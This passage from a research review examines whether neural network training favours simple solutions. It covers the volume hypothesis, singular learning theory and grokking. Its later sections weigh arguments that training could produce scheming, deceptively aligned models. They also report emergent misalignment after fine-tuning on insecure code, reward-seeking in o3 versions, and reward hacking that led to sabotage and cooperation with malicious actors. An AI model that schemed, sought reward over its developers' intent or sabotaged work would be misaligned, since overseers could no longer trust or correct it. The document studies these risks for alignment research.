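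Another way to test how much a network's generalisation depends on SGD is to find the weights without it. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew every weight of a small image classifier at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network fitted the training images. The classifier had more than 10,000 weights, and the training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes. A network of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the guessed networks generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that, among the weights that fit the training images, those that generalise occupy most of the volume, which they call the volume hypothesis.

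The comparison between guessed and trained networks depends on how one matches them. Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar loss, after rescaling the weights of each layer, and acknowledged that SGD would do much better if they did not match the networks by loss.

The scale of the starting weights also affects how SGD compares with guessing, as Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They trained networks on 16 images of zeros and sevens. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing reached 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%. Large weights make the network's outputs very confident, so once it classifies the training images correctly, the loss and its gradient are almost zero and training effectively stops. The scale makes no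 difference to guessing, because in a ReLU network it changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class.

Peleg and Hein then took networks that random guessing had found, which already fitted the training images, and trained them further with SGD. This improved nearly all of them. Peleg and Hein conclude that the solutions that generalise best occupy only a small part of the volume that fits such a small training set.

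Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Widening them improved the results of SGD but left those of guessing about the same, and the probability that a random network fits the data stayed constant. This matches the claim by Valle Pérez and colleagues that P(f) hardly changes as a network grows, but it also means that P(f) does not explain why wider networks do better with SGD. Deeper networks did worse with guessing, and the same or worse with SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

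Sixteen images is a very small training set, and the computation needed for guessing grows so quickly with the amount of data that nobody can use it on ordinary training sets. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoids guessing by giving each weight only two possible values, −1 and 1, and estimating how many of the 2^N settings of N weights have each combination of training and test accuracy. It uses a random walk over the settings that becomes less likely to visit a combination the more often it has been there. The visit counts and the penalties on repeat visits together give an estimate of the number of settings for each combination, even when these numbers differ by many orders of magnitude.

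They applied this to three networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, using 30, 300 and 600 training images of handwritten digits and clothes. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* reports a similar trend: SGD and the posterior agree more closely as the training set grows from 1,000 to 20,000 digits. The first premise therefore seems to hold better with more data, though 600 images is still a small training set. The weights in this experiment take only two values, so they have no small neighbourhoods and no learning coefficient, and the results are evidence only about P(f).

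### A theorem about random networks that fit the data

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random guessing generalises under certain conditions. Suppose a ReLU network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true function, and the learner picks at random a network of width W and depth D from all those that fit n noiseless examples. With high probability, the fraction of new inputs on which the chosen network is wrong is at most of the order of

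w·d·W·D / n,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof shows that one can embed the small network in the large one in very many ways, and that these copies take up far more volume than the networks that fit the data but generalise badly. It requires the small network to keep working when its weights change slightly, since a single setting of continuous weights has no volume. Madhow and Wang prove a similar result for training sets in which an adversary has corrupted some of the labels.

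The bound is useful mainly because it does not depend on the optimiser, but its values are large. For w = 5, d = 2, W = 1,000, D = 10, ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights between −1 and 1, and a precision of 0.01, the logarithmic factor in the theorem is about 55 (including its dependence on d). If we set the remaining constant to 1, the bound on the error is 2.75 million divided by n. Guaranteeing an error below 10% then takes about 27 million examples, three times the number of weights in the large network. But the bound grows in proportion to W, while the number of weights grows in proportion to W². With W = 10,000, the same guarantee takes about 275 million examples, and the network has about 900 million weights. The theorem therefore covers some networks with more weights than examples, where generalisation is most puzzling, but in this example only with very large training sets.

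The λ* in Nagayasu and Watanabe's free energy bound does not grow with the width of the large network. Their constant term includes the penalty for keeping the spare weights from affecting the network's output, and Madhow and Wang's result includes this penalty explicitly.

### The volume around a trained network

Random sampling can't estimate the volume around a large trained network, so Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights and move in random directions until the network's predictions differ from the original by more than 0.01 nats on average. They use the distances to estimate the volume of the region, weighted by the distribution of initial weights. A simple average over random directions is almost always far too small, because in a space with millions of dimensions most of the volume lies in the few directions in which the region extends furthest. They therefore sample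 more often in directions that the optimiser's records indicate are flat.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that for Pythia 31M, a small language model, the starting distribution would produce a network this close to the trained one with probability 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, but computers store a weight in at most 32, so the true probability is probably much higher unless training moved the weights far outside their initial range. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

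They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, both trained on CIFAR10. One was "poisoned" by adding a term to its loss that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of "poison" images, so it fitted the training images but generalised poorly. At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller volume around it, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but for much of training it had the larger volume. The order changed at about 30,000 steps, which is also when the losses on the validation and poison images moved sharply apart.

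This supports the idea that networks that generalise occupy more of parameter space, but it is only weak evidence about λ. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance ε, the volume shrank roughly like ε^(n/2), where n here is the number of weights. A regular model, which has no degeneracy, would behave this way, whereas measured LLCs are far below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the discrepancy comes either from their use of the difference in predictions instead of the training loss, or from the normal prior, which limits how much flat directions can contribute.

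The method itself may be a third cause. Almost every random direction has some component along a steep direction of the loss, so the distance to the edge shrinks like √ε in nearly all the directions sampled. Raising this distance to the power n gives ε^(n/2), however many flat directions there are.

The volume around one network also doesn't determine how likely training is to find that kind of network. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that many small minima can together take up more space than a few large ones, so there may be flatter minima that gradient descent never finds.

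### Parities and pseudorandom functions

Some functions are easy for a Bayesian learner to learn but practically impossible for gradient descent. The standard example is a parity over a hidden subset of the input bits. Each input is 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if 50 particular bits, unknown to the learner, contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

A network with 50 ReLU units can compute this function. Each unit adds up the 50 relevant bits and subtracts its own threshold, and the output layer combines the units' outputs into a zigzag function of the sum. This takes about 5,100 weights. If ten bits are enough to specify each weight, Bushnaq's bound limits the total loss of a Bayesian learner with this network to about 51,000 bits over any number of examples. Over a million examples, that averages at most about 0.05 bits per label.

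Mingard's Bayesian sampler failed on parities of six and seven bits because specifying such a parity in that network takes far more than 128 bits, and there were only 128 possible inputs to learn from.

To see why gradient descent fails, write the labels as +1 and −1.

1. With a squared loss, the only part of the gradient that depends on the target is an average of the label times some function g of the input.
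2. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated with each other. The squared correlations of g with all the parities therefore add up to at most the average of g².
3. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 bits out of 100. For a typical choice, the squared correlation is at most about 10⁻²⁹ of the average of g², so the gradient is practically the same whichever parity is the true one.
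4. The random error in an average over N examples shrinks like 1/√N. It would take about 10²⁹ examples for the signal to exceed this error.

The same reasoning applies to any method that uses the data only through such averages. Short parities can be learned, because there are only 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews earlier research in which standard networks learned such sparse parities after a long period without visible progress.

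Pseudorandom functions make the gap larger. These are short programs with a secret key, and without the key no fast algorithm can tell their outputs from random ones. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the program outputs one bit for each input. After 150 labels, the chance that at least one wrong key fits them all is about one in four million, so a Bayesian learner that considers every key would identify the right one. If the function is secure, SGD cannot find the key, because SGD on a network of practical size is a fast algorithm.

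Paren trained transformers and simple layered networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) on parities over half of the input bits, sometimes with noisy labels. The transformers handled noise better than the MLPs but longer parities worse. The MLPs improved steadily with more data, while the transformers could get worse. Doubling a transformer's width and number of training steps, with 30 times as many examples, lowered its test accuracy. A Bayesian learner does not, on average, predict worse when it has more data.

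Paren traced the effect to the speed of training, since accuracy on the training examples was also low when the training set was large. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the number of training steps grew in proportion to the data. The comparison between the two architectures is confounded because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs, and only the transformers used weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training). The comparison between transformers trained on different amounts of data is more direct.

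These examples refute the first premise as a general claim, since a solution can hold nearly all of the posterior without gradient descent ever reaching it. They don't show that the premise fails for photographs or text. In the research that Paren reviews, SGD efficiently learns functions of a few inputs when they can be built up in steps that each improve the predictions. A parity can't be learned this way, because knowing 49 of the 50 bits is no better than knowing none. In many natural tasks, partial solutions do improve the predictions, so the premise remains plausible for them.

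### How degeneracy can slow training

Singular learning theory favours solutions around which the loss is flat, but gradient descent moves slowly there. For example, the one-weight errors K = w² and K = w⁶ have λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/6. The table gives the time it takes to reach a given error in each case when w starts at 1 and follows the gradient downhill continuously.

| Error to reach | Time for K = w² (λ = 1/2) | Time for K = w⁶ (λ = 1/6) |
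|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 | 19 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 | 417 |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.9 | 4.2 million |

Gradient descent reduces the error slightly faster at first for the more degenerate solution, w⁶, and then much more slowly. With a million examples, the posterior around w⁶ is spread over errors of about 10⁻⁶, and gradient descent takes 120 times as long to reach that error for w⁶ as for w².

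Degenerate regions can also slow training on the way to a better solution. Suppose a model multiplies several weights that all start at 0.1, and their product should be 1. The loss is almost flat around zero because each weight's gradient contains the product of all the others. The product reaches 0.5 after 2.3 units of time with two weights, and after 12.5 million with ten. A Bayesian learner has no such delay because it does not have to move from one setting of the weights to another.

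Noise changes this picture because it lets SGD wander along flat directions. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the degeneracies of the loss determine how easily SGD can move. It derives that, with reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a version of the posterior that accounts for which parameters SGD can reach. Its experiments on several models and datasets agree with this. The result supports a modified first premise within a region, but it doesn't establish which region SGD enters first, and that affects whether SGD finds a memorising or a generalising solution.

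*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* studies the same problem in noisy gradient descent with small steps on a fixed training set. It also mentions proofs that SGD converges to singular solutions, but these cover only models with a particular quadratic parametrisation.

### Memorising and generalising solutions in modular addition

Grokking, the late switch from memorised pairs to a general method, seems to involve competition between two regions of parameter space. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies it in networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, for which formulas for the learning coefficient λ can be derived.

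For addition modulo p, each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. As with ReLU units, rescaling leaves one of these 3p directions free. A network of K units with no special relations between them therefore has

λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

as long as K is not too large. With p = 53, each unit adds 79. Cullen and colleagues remark that a solution with fewer distinct units can have a correspondingly lower λ, under some conditions. From formulas for the memorising and generalising stages of training, they conclude that the network moves from a region with a higher LLC to one with a lower LLC. Their estimates of the LLC from the training data followed the onset of generalisation.

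This supports premise 3, since the general method has the lower coefficient and is the simpler algorithm by most standards. The evidence for premise 2 is weaker. Cullen and colleagues point out that λ ranks the regions for a Bayesian learner with a growing amount of data, whereas grokking happens with a fixed training set, and the dynamics of SGD determine when it happens.

The formula may not even rank the regions correctly at this sample size. If p = 53 and the training set contains 40% of the 2,809 pairs, n is 1,124 and log n is 7.0. Guessing at random has a total loss of about 4,460 nats, so under the formula a perfect fit beats guessing only if λ is below about 635, which corresponds to eight hidden units with no special relations. For networks that use many more units, the omitted terms must be large, and we cannot tell from a difference in λ which region has more of the posterior.

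Weight decay is another confound. The loss that Cullen and colleagues analyse includes a penalty on large weights in both layers, and other researchers have linked grokking to changes in the size of the weights. If the generalising solution has smaller weights, the penalty alone could move the network towards it, whatever the solution's λ. Training without the penalty, or comparing solutions with equally large weights, would help separate the two causes.

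Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. The study trained 500 networks on 40% of the pairs for p = 53, and 168 networks grokked. Lakkapragada borrowed a law from chemistry that relates reaction speed to energy, and plotted the logarithm of the time to grok against the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped downwards, but the points were widely scattered.

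Lakkapragada counts this as support, although the formula in the paper predicts an upward slope unless its temperature factor is negative. The chemical law also concerns the height of the barrier between two states, which the study did not measure. A similar test on the small network that switches between polygons was inconclusive, and the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. The study therefore supports neither premise 2 nor premise 3.

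### λ and the difficulty of the task

Lakkapragada also trained three families of models to measure how the LLC changes with the difficulty of a problem. This followed a 2023 project by Nina Panickssery and Vaintrob, who found that the LLC of networks that generalise on modular addition grows in proportion to p.

The first family was low-rank linear networks, which multiply a 100-dimensional input by two matrices with r units between them. The theoretical coefficient is r(200 − r)/2, and the estimates followed a curve of the same shape with terms about 13% too small. This result is a good check of the estimator, and it fits premise 3 because the rank of a linear map is an independent measure of simplicity.

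The second family was autoencoders, which compress an input into r numbers and then reconstruct it. The LLC grew almost exactly in proportion to r (R² = 0.998). But Lakkapragada changed the width of the network together with the rank of the data, and each extra unit in the middle layer adds 257 parameters, so the LLC could have grown because the network got larger. Testing premise 3 would require training a network of fixed size on data of different ranks.

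In the third family, polynomials fitted to 500 points, the estimates were lower than half the number of parameters. This is probably because high powers of x are nearly the same function on a short interval, so many changes to the coefficients hardly affect the loss at the precision of the sampler. In addition, when a polynomial has more than 500 coefficients, some changes to them don't affect the loss on 500 points at all. Lakkapragada's explanation, that restricting the inputs to an interval makes different polynomials equivalent, can't be right, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

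The study's most interesting result for premise 3 is in a footnote. On a sine-wave regression problem, Lakkapragada compared a wide ReLU network, which served as the memorising solution, with a linear model built from sine and cosine functions, which served as the generalising one. The ReLU network had the lower LLC. This would contradict the claim that a low λ indicates the simpler solution if λ were comparable between the two models, but Skalse's objection already implies that it is not, because they have different parameter-function maps. The result is a reason not to use the LLC to rank models with different architectures, but it does not refute a version of premise 3 limited to solutions within one network.

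All these estimates depend on the sampler. Lakkapragada used 500 steps for the modular addition networks and 2,000 for the three families, and the step sizes differed by a factor of 300. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that Langevin sampling with a constant step size does not converge to the intended distribution, even for simple bowl-shaped losses. Shrinking the step size over time removes this error, but running the sampler for longer does not.

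### In-context regression and language models

In transformers that learn regression from examples in their input, the LLC can rise as the network specialises. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Liam Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next output in sequences of input-output pairs. Each sequence followed a linear rule with some noise, and the training rules came from a fixed list.

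A network can solve this task by fitting a line to the pairs it has seen, which works for any rule, or by working out which rules on the list match the pairs, which is more accurate on the training rules but fails on new ones. With a list of 1,000 rules that have eight coefficients each, the second method requires storing 8,000 numbers. For lists of intermediate length, the transformers first learned something close to line fitting and later replaced it with matching rules from the list, and the LLC rose.

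This result fits premise 3, since the method that needs a stored list has the higher coefficient. It also matches the pattern that the free energy formula predicts, in which a complex, more accurate solution overtakes a simple, less accurate one. But the formula describes what happens as the number of examples grows, while the experiment shows what happens over the course of training. The result therefore supports premise 2 only by analogy, and the analogy depends on premise 1. The result also shows that the simpler method can be less accurate on the training distribution, since the network stopped using it even though it generalised to new rules.

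The most direct comparison for language models is between the LLC and how far the weights can be compressed. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Einar Urdshals and colleagues (2025) compressed the Pythia models by methods such as storing each weight with fewer bits and replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones. They found that the LLC correlated closely, and in some cases linearly, with how much compression a model could tolerate. This supports a limited form of premise 3, in which simplicity means that the weights have a short description. The two measures are not fully independent, because rounding the weights and estimating the LLC both test how much the loss rises when the weights change. Compressible weights also do not show that the network's algorithm is a short program. The study compares estimates for given models, so it does not test whether a posterior would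 give more probability to the more compressible ones.

### Networks compared with an optimal compressor

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of simplicity that does not involve the geometry of the loss. It adds the number of bits needed to describe a solution to the number needed to describe the labels given that solution. The first number does not depend on how many examples there are, while the second grows in proportion to them. As the amount of data increases, the solution with the lowest total therefore changes from a simple, less accurate one to more complex ones that predict better.

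Suppose that a bird classifier could rely on the background, which takes 100 bits for the model and 0.1 extra bits per label. It could also rely on the bird's shape, which takes 2,000 bits and 0.02 extra bits per label, or on every available clue, which takes 10,000 bits and no extra bits. Using the background gives the shortest description up to 23,750 examples, using shape does from there to 400,000, and using all the clues does beyond that. If the background and the clues other than shape are unreliable in new places, the classifier will work well there only if it is trained on between 23,750 and 400,000 examples.

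Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks on handwritten digits to tell small digits from large ones. Each image had three clues to the label: the digit's shape, its colour, and a small watermark in the last column of pixels. The colour was easy to learn but unreliable. The watermark could be highly predictive, but using it required memorising a set of arbitrary patterns, and the researchers controlled the size of that set. The networks switched between the clues in the same order as the optimal compressor.

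This is good evidence that networks trade simplicity against accuracy as the free energy formula suggests. It supports neither premise 2 nor premise 3, because Marty and colleagues did not estimate λ, and their complexity cost does not grow with the number of examples as λ log n does. They estimated description length explicitly, using prequential coding, in which a learner predicts each label after training on the previous ones. They acknowledge that this length depends on the learner's built-in knowledge. If the learner is itself a neural network, a clue that counts as simple may just be one that networks learn quickly, which would make the agreement less surprising.

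## How alignment arguments use the claim

Some arguments about AI risk also assume that training favours simple solutions. They concern alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their developers intend. Many networks could behave well throughout training and then act differently afterwards, so predicting which one training will produce means arguing from inductive bias. The arguments use "simple" in different senses, and few of them refer to the learning coefficient λ.

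### Simplicity as a reason to expect scheming

A scheming model, also called a deceptively aligned one, behaves well in training only because doing so helps it pursue some other goal later. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that training produces such models by default. He considers two cases. In one, the outcome depends on the path training takes. In the other, which he thinks is slightly more likely, all runs end at roughly the simplest solution that fits the data. His argument for the second case has four premises.

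1. Training is demanding enough that a model does well only if it fully understands what the trainers want. All the candidates therefore contain the same knowledge of the world and the same machinery for planning, and they differ only in the goal that the machinery serves.
2. An aligned model has to store the trainers' objective, or a reliable pointer to it, and this takes many bits if the objective is complicated.
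3. A scheming model can store any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because from any such goal it can work out that it should behave well for now.
4. Training favours the model whose algorithm takes the fewest bits to specify in the weights.

It follows that training will probably produce a scheming model, and that the gap widens as the trainers' objective gets more complicated.

Hubinger also makes the argument by counting, using Buck Shlegeris's analogy of people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he shares God's values exactly, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal because he fears punishment. There is one Christ and a few Luthers, but a Pascal could care about anything, so there are a huge number of Pascals.

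Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, has pointed out that the counting argument and the appeal to short descriptions are closely related. Suppose a network has 60 bits for its goal, and describing the trainers' objective takes all 60. If marking a goal as long-term takes 20 bits, the other 40 can take any value, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, scheming settings for every aligned one. Hubinger would say that the trainers are 40 bits "underwater", and thinks that a 10-bit gap might be easy to overcome while a 10,000-bit gap might require a fundamentally different training process. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

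The experiments and theorems in the earlier sections only partly support the fourth premise. Hubinger cites the close match that Mingard and co-authors found between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling on handwritten digits. But their test digits came from the same source as the training digits. If, as Hubinger assumes, an aligned model and a scheming one behave identically on such data, the experiment cannot show which one gradient descent would find.

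One bit of code can also fix many bits of weights, about 40,000 in Bushnaq's construction for storing a program in a transformer. At that rate, an aligned goal that took 10 more bits of code would fix about 400,000 more bits of weights. An estimate of the gap in code length is therefore little guide to the gap in volume unless we know how many bits of weights each bit of code fixes.

A bias towards fast algorithms would favour the aligned model, because a scheming model has to do extra reasoning on every input to get from its own goal to the behaviour the trainers want. Hubinger accepts this but doubts that such a bias helps much. In an experiment on machine translation, the smallest networks that could fit the training data had the worst test error, so selecting for small, fast models would harm their performance. Singular learning theory does not help here either, because running time hardly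 affects λ in Murfet and Troiani's noisy programs.

However, Joe Carlsmith notes in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023) that the reasoning may require extra machinery, which would make the model more complex. If it does, the candidates differ in more than their goals, and the first premise fails.

### Counting functions and counting weights

Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, a non-scheming model needs fairly specific goals to score well, while a scheming model can score well with a very wide range of goals. More scheming models therefore score well, so we should expect a scheming model, other things being equal. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more convincing. In that version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a scheming model, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. People still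 make arguments of this form, and *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) gives the general pattern that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) answer the counting argument with a parody. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so nearly every function that fits the examples would get only about 0.005% of the other questions right. Real networks learn to add, although by the logic of the count, training should produce a network that only memorises the examples.

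They argue that both counts assume, without justification, that all the possibilities are equally likely. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of indifference, and it gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. They also object to the idea that a model has a separate slot for its goal, because networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. The researcher John Wentworth replied that evolution also shapes organisms as wholes, yet organisms are very modular.

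Hubinger's main reply was that a valid argument must count programs or parameter settings, whereas the parody counts functions. Suppose a network has 20,000 bits of weights. Storing 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits, which leaves about 5,800 free. If a program for addition takes 2,000 bits, it leaves 18,000 free, so there are about 2¹²²⁰⁰ times as many settings that add as settings that memorise. Counting parameter settings therefore predicts generalisation, which counting functions rules out. Spare units lower λ in a tanh network for the same reason.

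So the volume of parameter space justifies counting as a method, but not the particular count of Christs and Pascals. Alexander Turner, a critic of these arguments, pointed out that any network with internal symmetries has infinitely many equivalent weight settings, so "one Christ" cannot be a count of settings. Belrose asked for a count based on the prior of a very wide network, which researchers can calculate, but had not seen one. Hubinger agreed that this was the right kind of argument, but added that it is hard to connect such a prior to a property like deception.

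The geometry of the loss supports one step in the case for scheming. A successful schemer behaves the same in training whether its long-term goal is gold coins or stamps, so the weights that encode that goal can vary freely and add nothing to λ. The weights that encode an aligned goal can't vary freely, because errors in them change the model's behaviour in training. All else being equal, a scheming model with 100 fewer weights that mattered would have a λ lower by 50. At a million examples, the λ log n term would then favour it by about 1,000 bits, and the advantage would grow with more data because both models fit the data equally well.

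But everything else is probably not equal, because the weights that carry out the extra reasoning would also affect λ. None of these arguments includes an estimate of how many such weights there are. The sign of the difference in λ is therefore unknown, so the volume argument currently supports neither side.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Justifying so low a figure requires evidence that training disfavours scheming, not only a refutation of an argument for it. They offer some evidence, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a scheming model must switch behaviour abruptly on subtle cues. Common network designs do have this bias, but training can overcome it, since networks learn modular addition, whose output jumps with every small change of input. Belrose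 and Pope also note that if simplicity is measured by code length in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, "simple" just means "likely". Furman warned of the same circularity for λ.

### A simpler solution that is slightly wrong

Researchers who work on singular learning theory make a different argument, which does not assume that the model deceives anyone. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that most alignment methods, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning from human ratings, work by changing the data a model learns from.

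1. Suppose the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that the aligned solution has the lowest expected loss.
2. A shortcut may follow the specification in most cases, ignore its exceptions and subtle distinctions, and have a lower λ.
3. By the free energy formula, the posterior prefers the shortcut while n/log n is smaller than the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss.
4. Gradient descent moves through solutions in roughly the order in which the posterior would prefer them as n grows.

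Training could therefore reach the shortcut, and perhaps stay there, even though the developers specified exactly what they wanted.

This is the same trade-off between a simpler and a more accurate solution as in the background section, where the preference switched at about 9,100 examples. In an alignment setting, the two solutions' losses differ only on cases where the shortcut goes wrong. Suppose the shortcut's λ is lower by 100 and its loss is 5 nats higher on each such case. The table shows when the aligned solution overtakes it.

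| How often the shortcut goes wrong | Examples needed | Telling cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.0 million | 298 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 248,000 | 248 |
| 1 in 100 | 19,800 | 198 |

The total number of examples varies by a factor of 150, but the number of telling cases hardly changes. Developers who know where a shortcut would fail could therefore correct it by adding a few hundred well-chosen examples. This fits an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, cited in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay. They trained a model on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the model learned to run to the right. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training episodes was enough to make the model go for the coin instead.

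This remedy does not work against scheming. If a scheming model behaves perfectly throughout training, no training example exposes the scheming, so the loss term in the formula is zero and more data of the same kind can't train it away.

The argument about shortcuts requires less of the theory than Hubinger's argument does. It compares two solutions within one network, so it doesn't matter that λ means something different in another architecture, and it doesn't require a low λ to mean a short program. It does require the terms omitted from the formula to cancel. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explicitly assume this, but the terms need not cancel at moderate n.

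The fourth step is also uncertain. In the interview with Filan, Murfet, a co-author of the paper, said that the step from more Bayesian data to more gradient steps has no rigorous justification, so experiments have to check whether the two processes are similar. Murfet's group trained language models with about three million parameters and found four or five distinct stages of learning, most of them invisible in the loss curve. In the paper's own example, the transformer replaced line fitting with a stored list of rules as its estimated λ rose. Line fitting was the simpler solution and the one that worked on new rules, so a stronger preference for simplicity would have improved generalisation.

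The "simple but misaligned" and "complex but aligned" solutions in the paper are hypothetical. The paper doesn't measure λ for either, and neither does Hubinger's talk or Belrose and Pope's essay. A comparison would need two networks of the same architecture that behave alike on the training data, one aligned and one built to scheme. Researchers would estimate λ for each on that data with the same sampler settings, and they would also need the total volume around each solution.

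### Narrow data and general misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment come closer to testing which of two solutions training prefers. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on computer code with security holes, and the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training data fit both a narrow solution, in which the model writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged, and a general one, in which it is harmful on all tasks. The narrow solution needs an extra condition that specifies when to misbehave. A preference for solutions with fewer conditions would explain why training often finds the general one.

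Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion parameters. They also produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, which alters a weight matrix by adding the product of one column and one row. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, that means 10,000 new numbers instead of 25 million. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, against 67% in earlier work, so the misalignment was not a by-product of general damage. Soligo and colleagues (2026) then compared the general solution with the narrow one directly. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. A low λ should also indicate a stable solution, meaning one that survives small changes to its weights, but neither measure is an estimate of λ.

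Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing narrow solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several schedules that raise and lower the learning rate to push training into different minima. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other topics. The differences were small and shrank as they tested on more questions. This fits a preference for the general solution, but the search covered only one dataset, and the schedules may not have moved training out of the region where every run starts.

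Another of their results suggests a rival explanation. They trained the model on answers to chemistry questions from the website Stack Exchange, using one dataset of the most upvoted answers and one of the most downvoted. Both datasets made the model more misaligned in general, and the downvoted answers had the larger effect. Good chemistry answers contain no harmful pattern to generalise, so part of the effect may be that further training erases earlier safety training.

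The general solution is also less general than it first appeared. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between 822 test prompts and the training data, using the original model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, prompts further from the training data tended to draw less harmful answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The team averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Both choices strengthen the reported correlation, though the relation held across many layers.

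Converting the training data to another format without changing its content, such as turning medical advice into computer code, roughly halved the rate of misalignment. Li and colleagues also looked for the direction in activation space that separates misaligned answers from normal ones. Models trained on medical and financial advice had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model even made it more misaligned.

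If training selected a single simple solution, "be harmful", misalignment should not depend so much on format and distance. The results fit better with the title claim of *You Are What You Eat*, that data shape which solution a model learns. They also count against the idea that the model adopts an evil character, at least if that character is supposed to be the same whatever the data. However, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found internal features associated with a misaligned persona that can steer the behaviour, which supports a version of the evil-character idea.

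Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so the easiest solution to reach is the one closest to what the model already contains. Fine-tuning results therefore don't measure a preference for simplicity in training from scratch. The same solution may be a small change from one starting point and a large change from another. A Bayesian account should therefore use a prior concentrated around the starting weights, which most of the theorems about λ do not consider.

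### Strategies that reinforcement learning favours

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. One worry is that the model will learn to seek reward itself instead of doing the task as its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

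Reward-seeking is a general strategy, meaning that it works in every environment. The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that varied training therefore favours it. Every environment strengthens a general strategy, while a trick for one game is strengthened only by that game. In the model, even a general strategy that starts with a very low probability can come to dominate if training is diverse enough. The advantage comes from how often training rewards the strategy, so the argument doesn't rely on λ or short programs.

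A model's starting point also matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning influence which ones grow. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several simple motivations that would score as well as possible in training, and that such motivations are far from certain to arise. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting, may help aligned motivations score nearly as well.

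*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward without becoming broadly malicious. The paper contrasts this with experiments by Anthropic, in which reward hacking in real coding environments led to sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. Whether training finds the narrow or the general solution evidently depends on the setup, and a fixed preference for simplicity would not explain the difference.

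### Control as error correction

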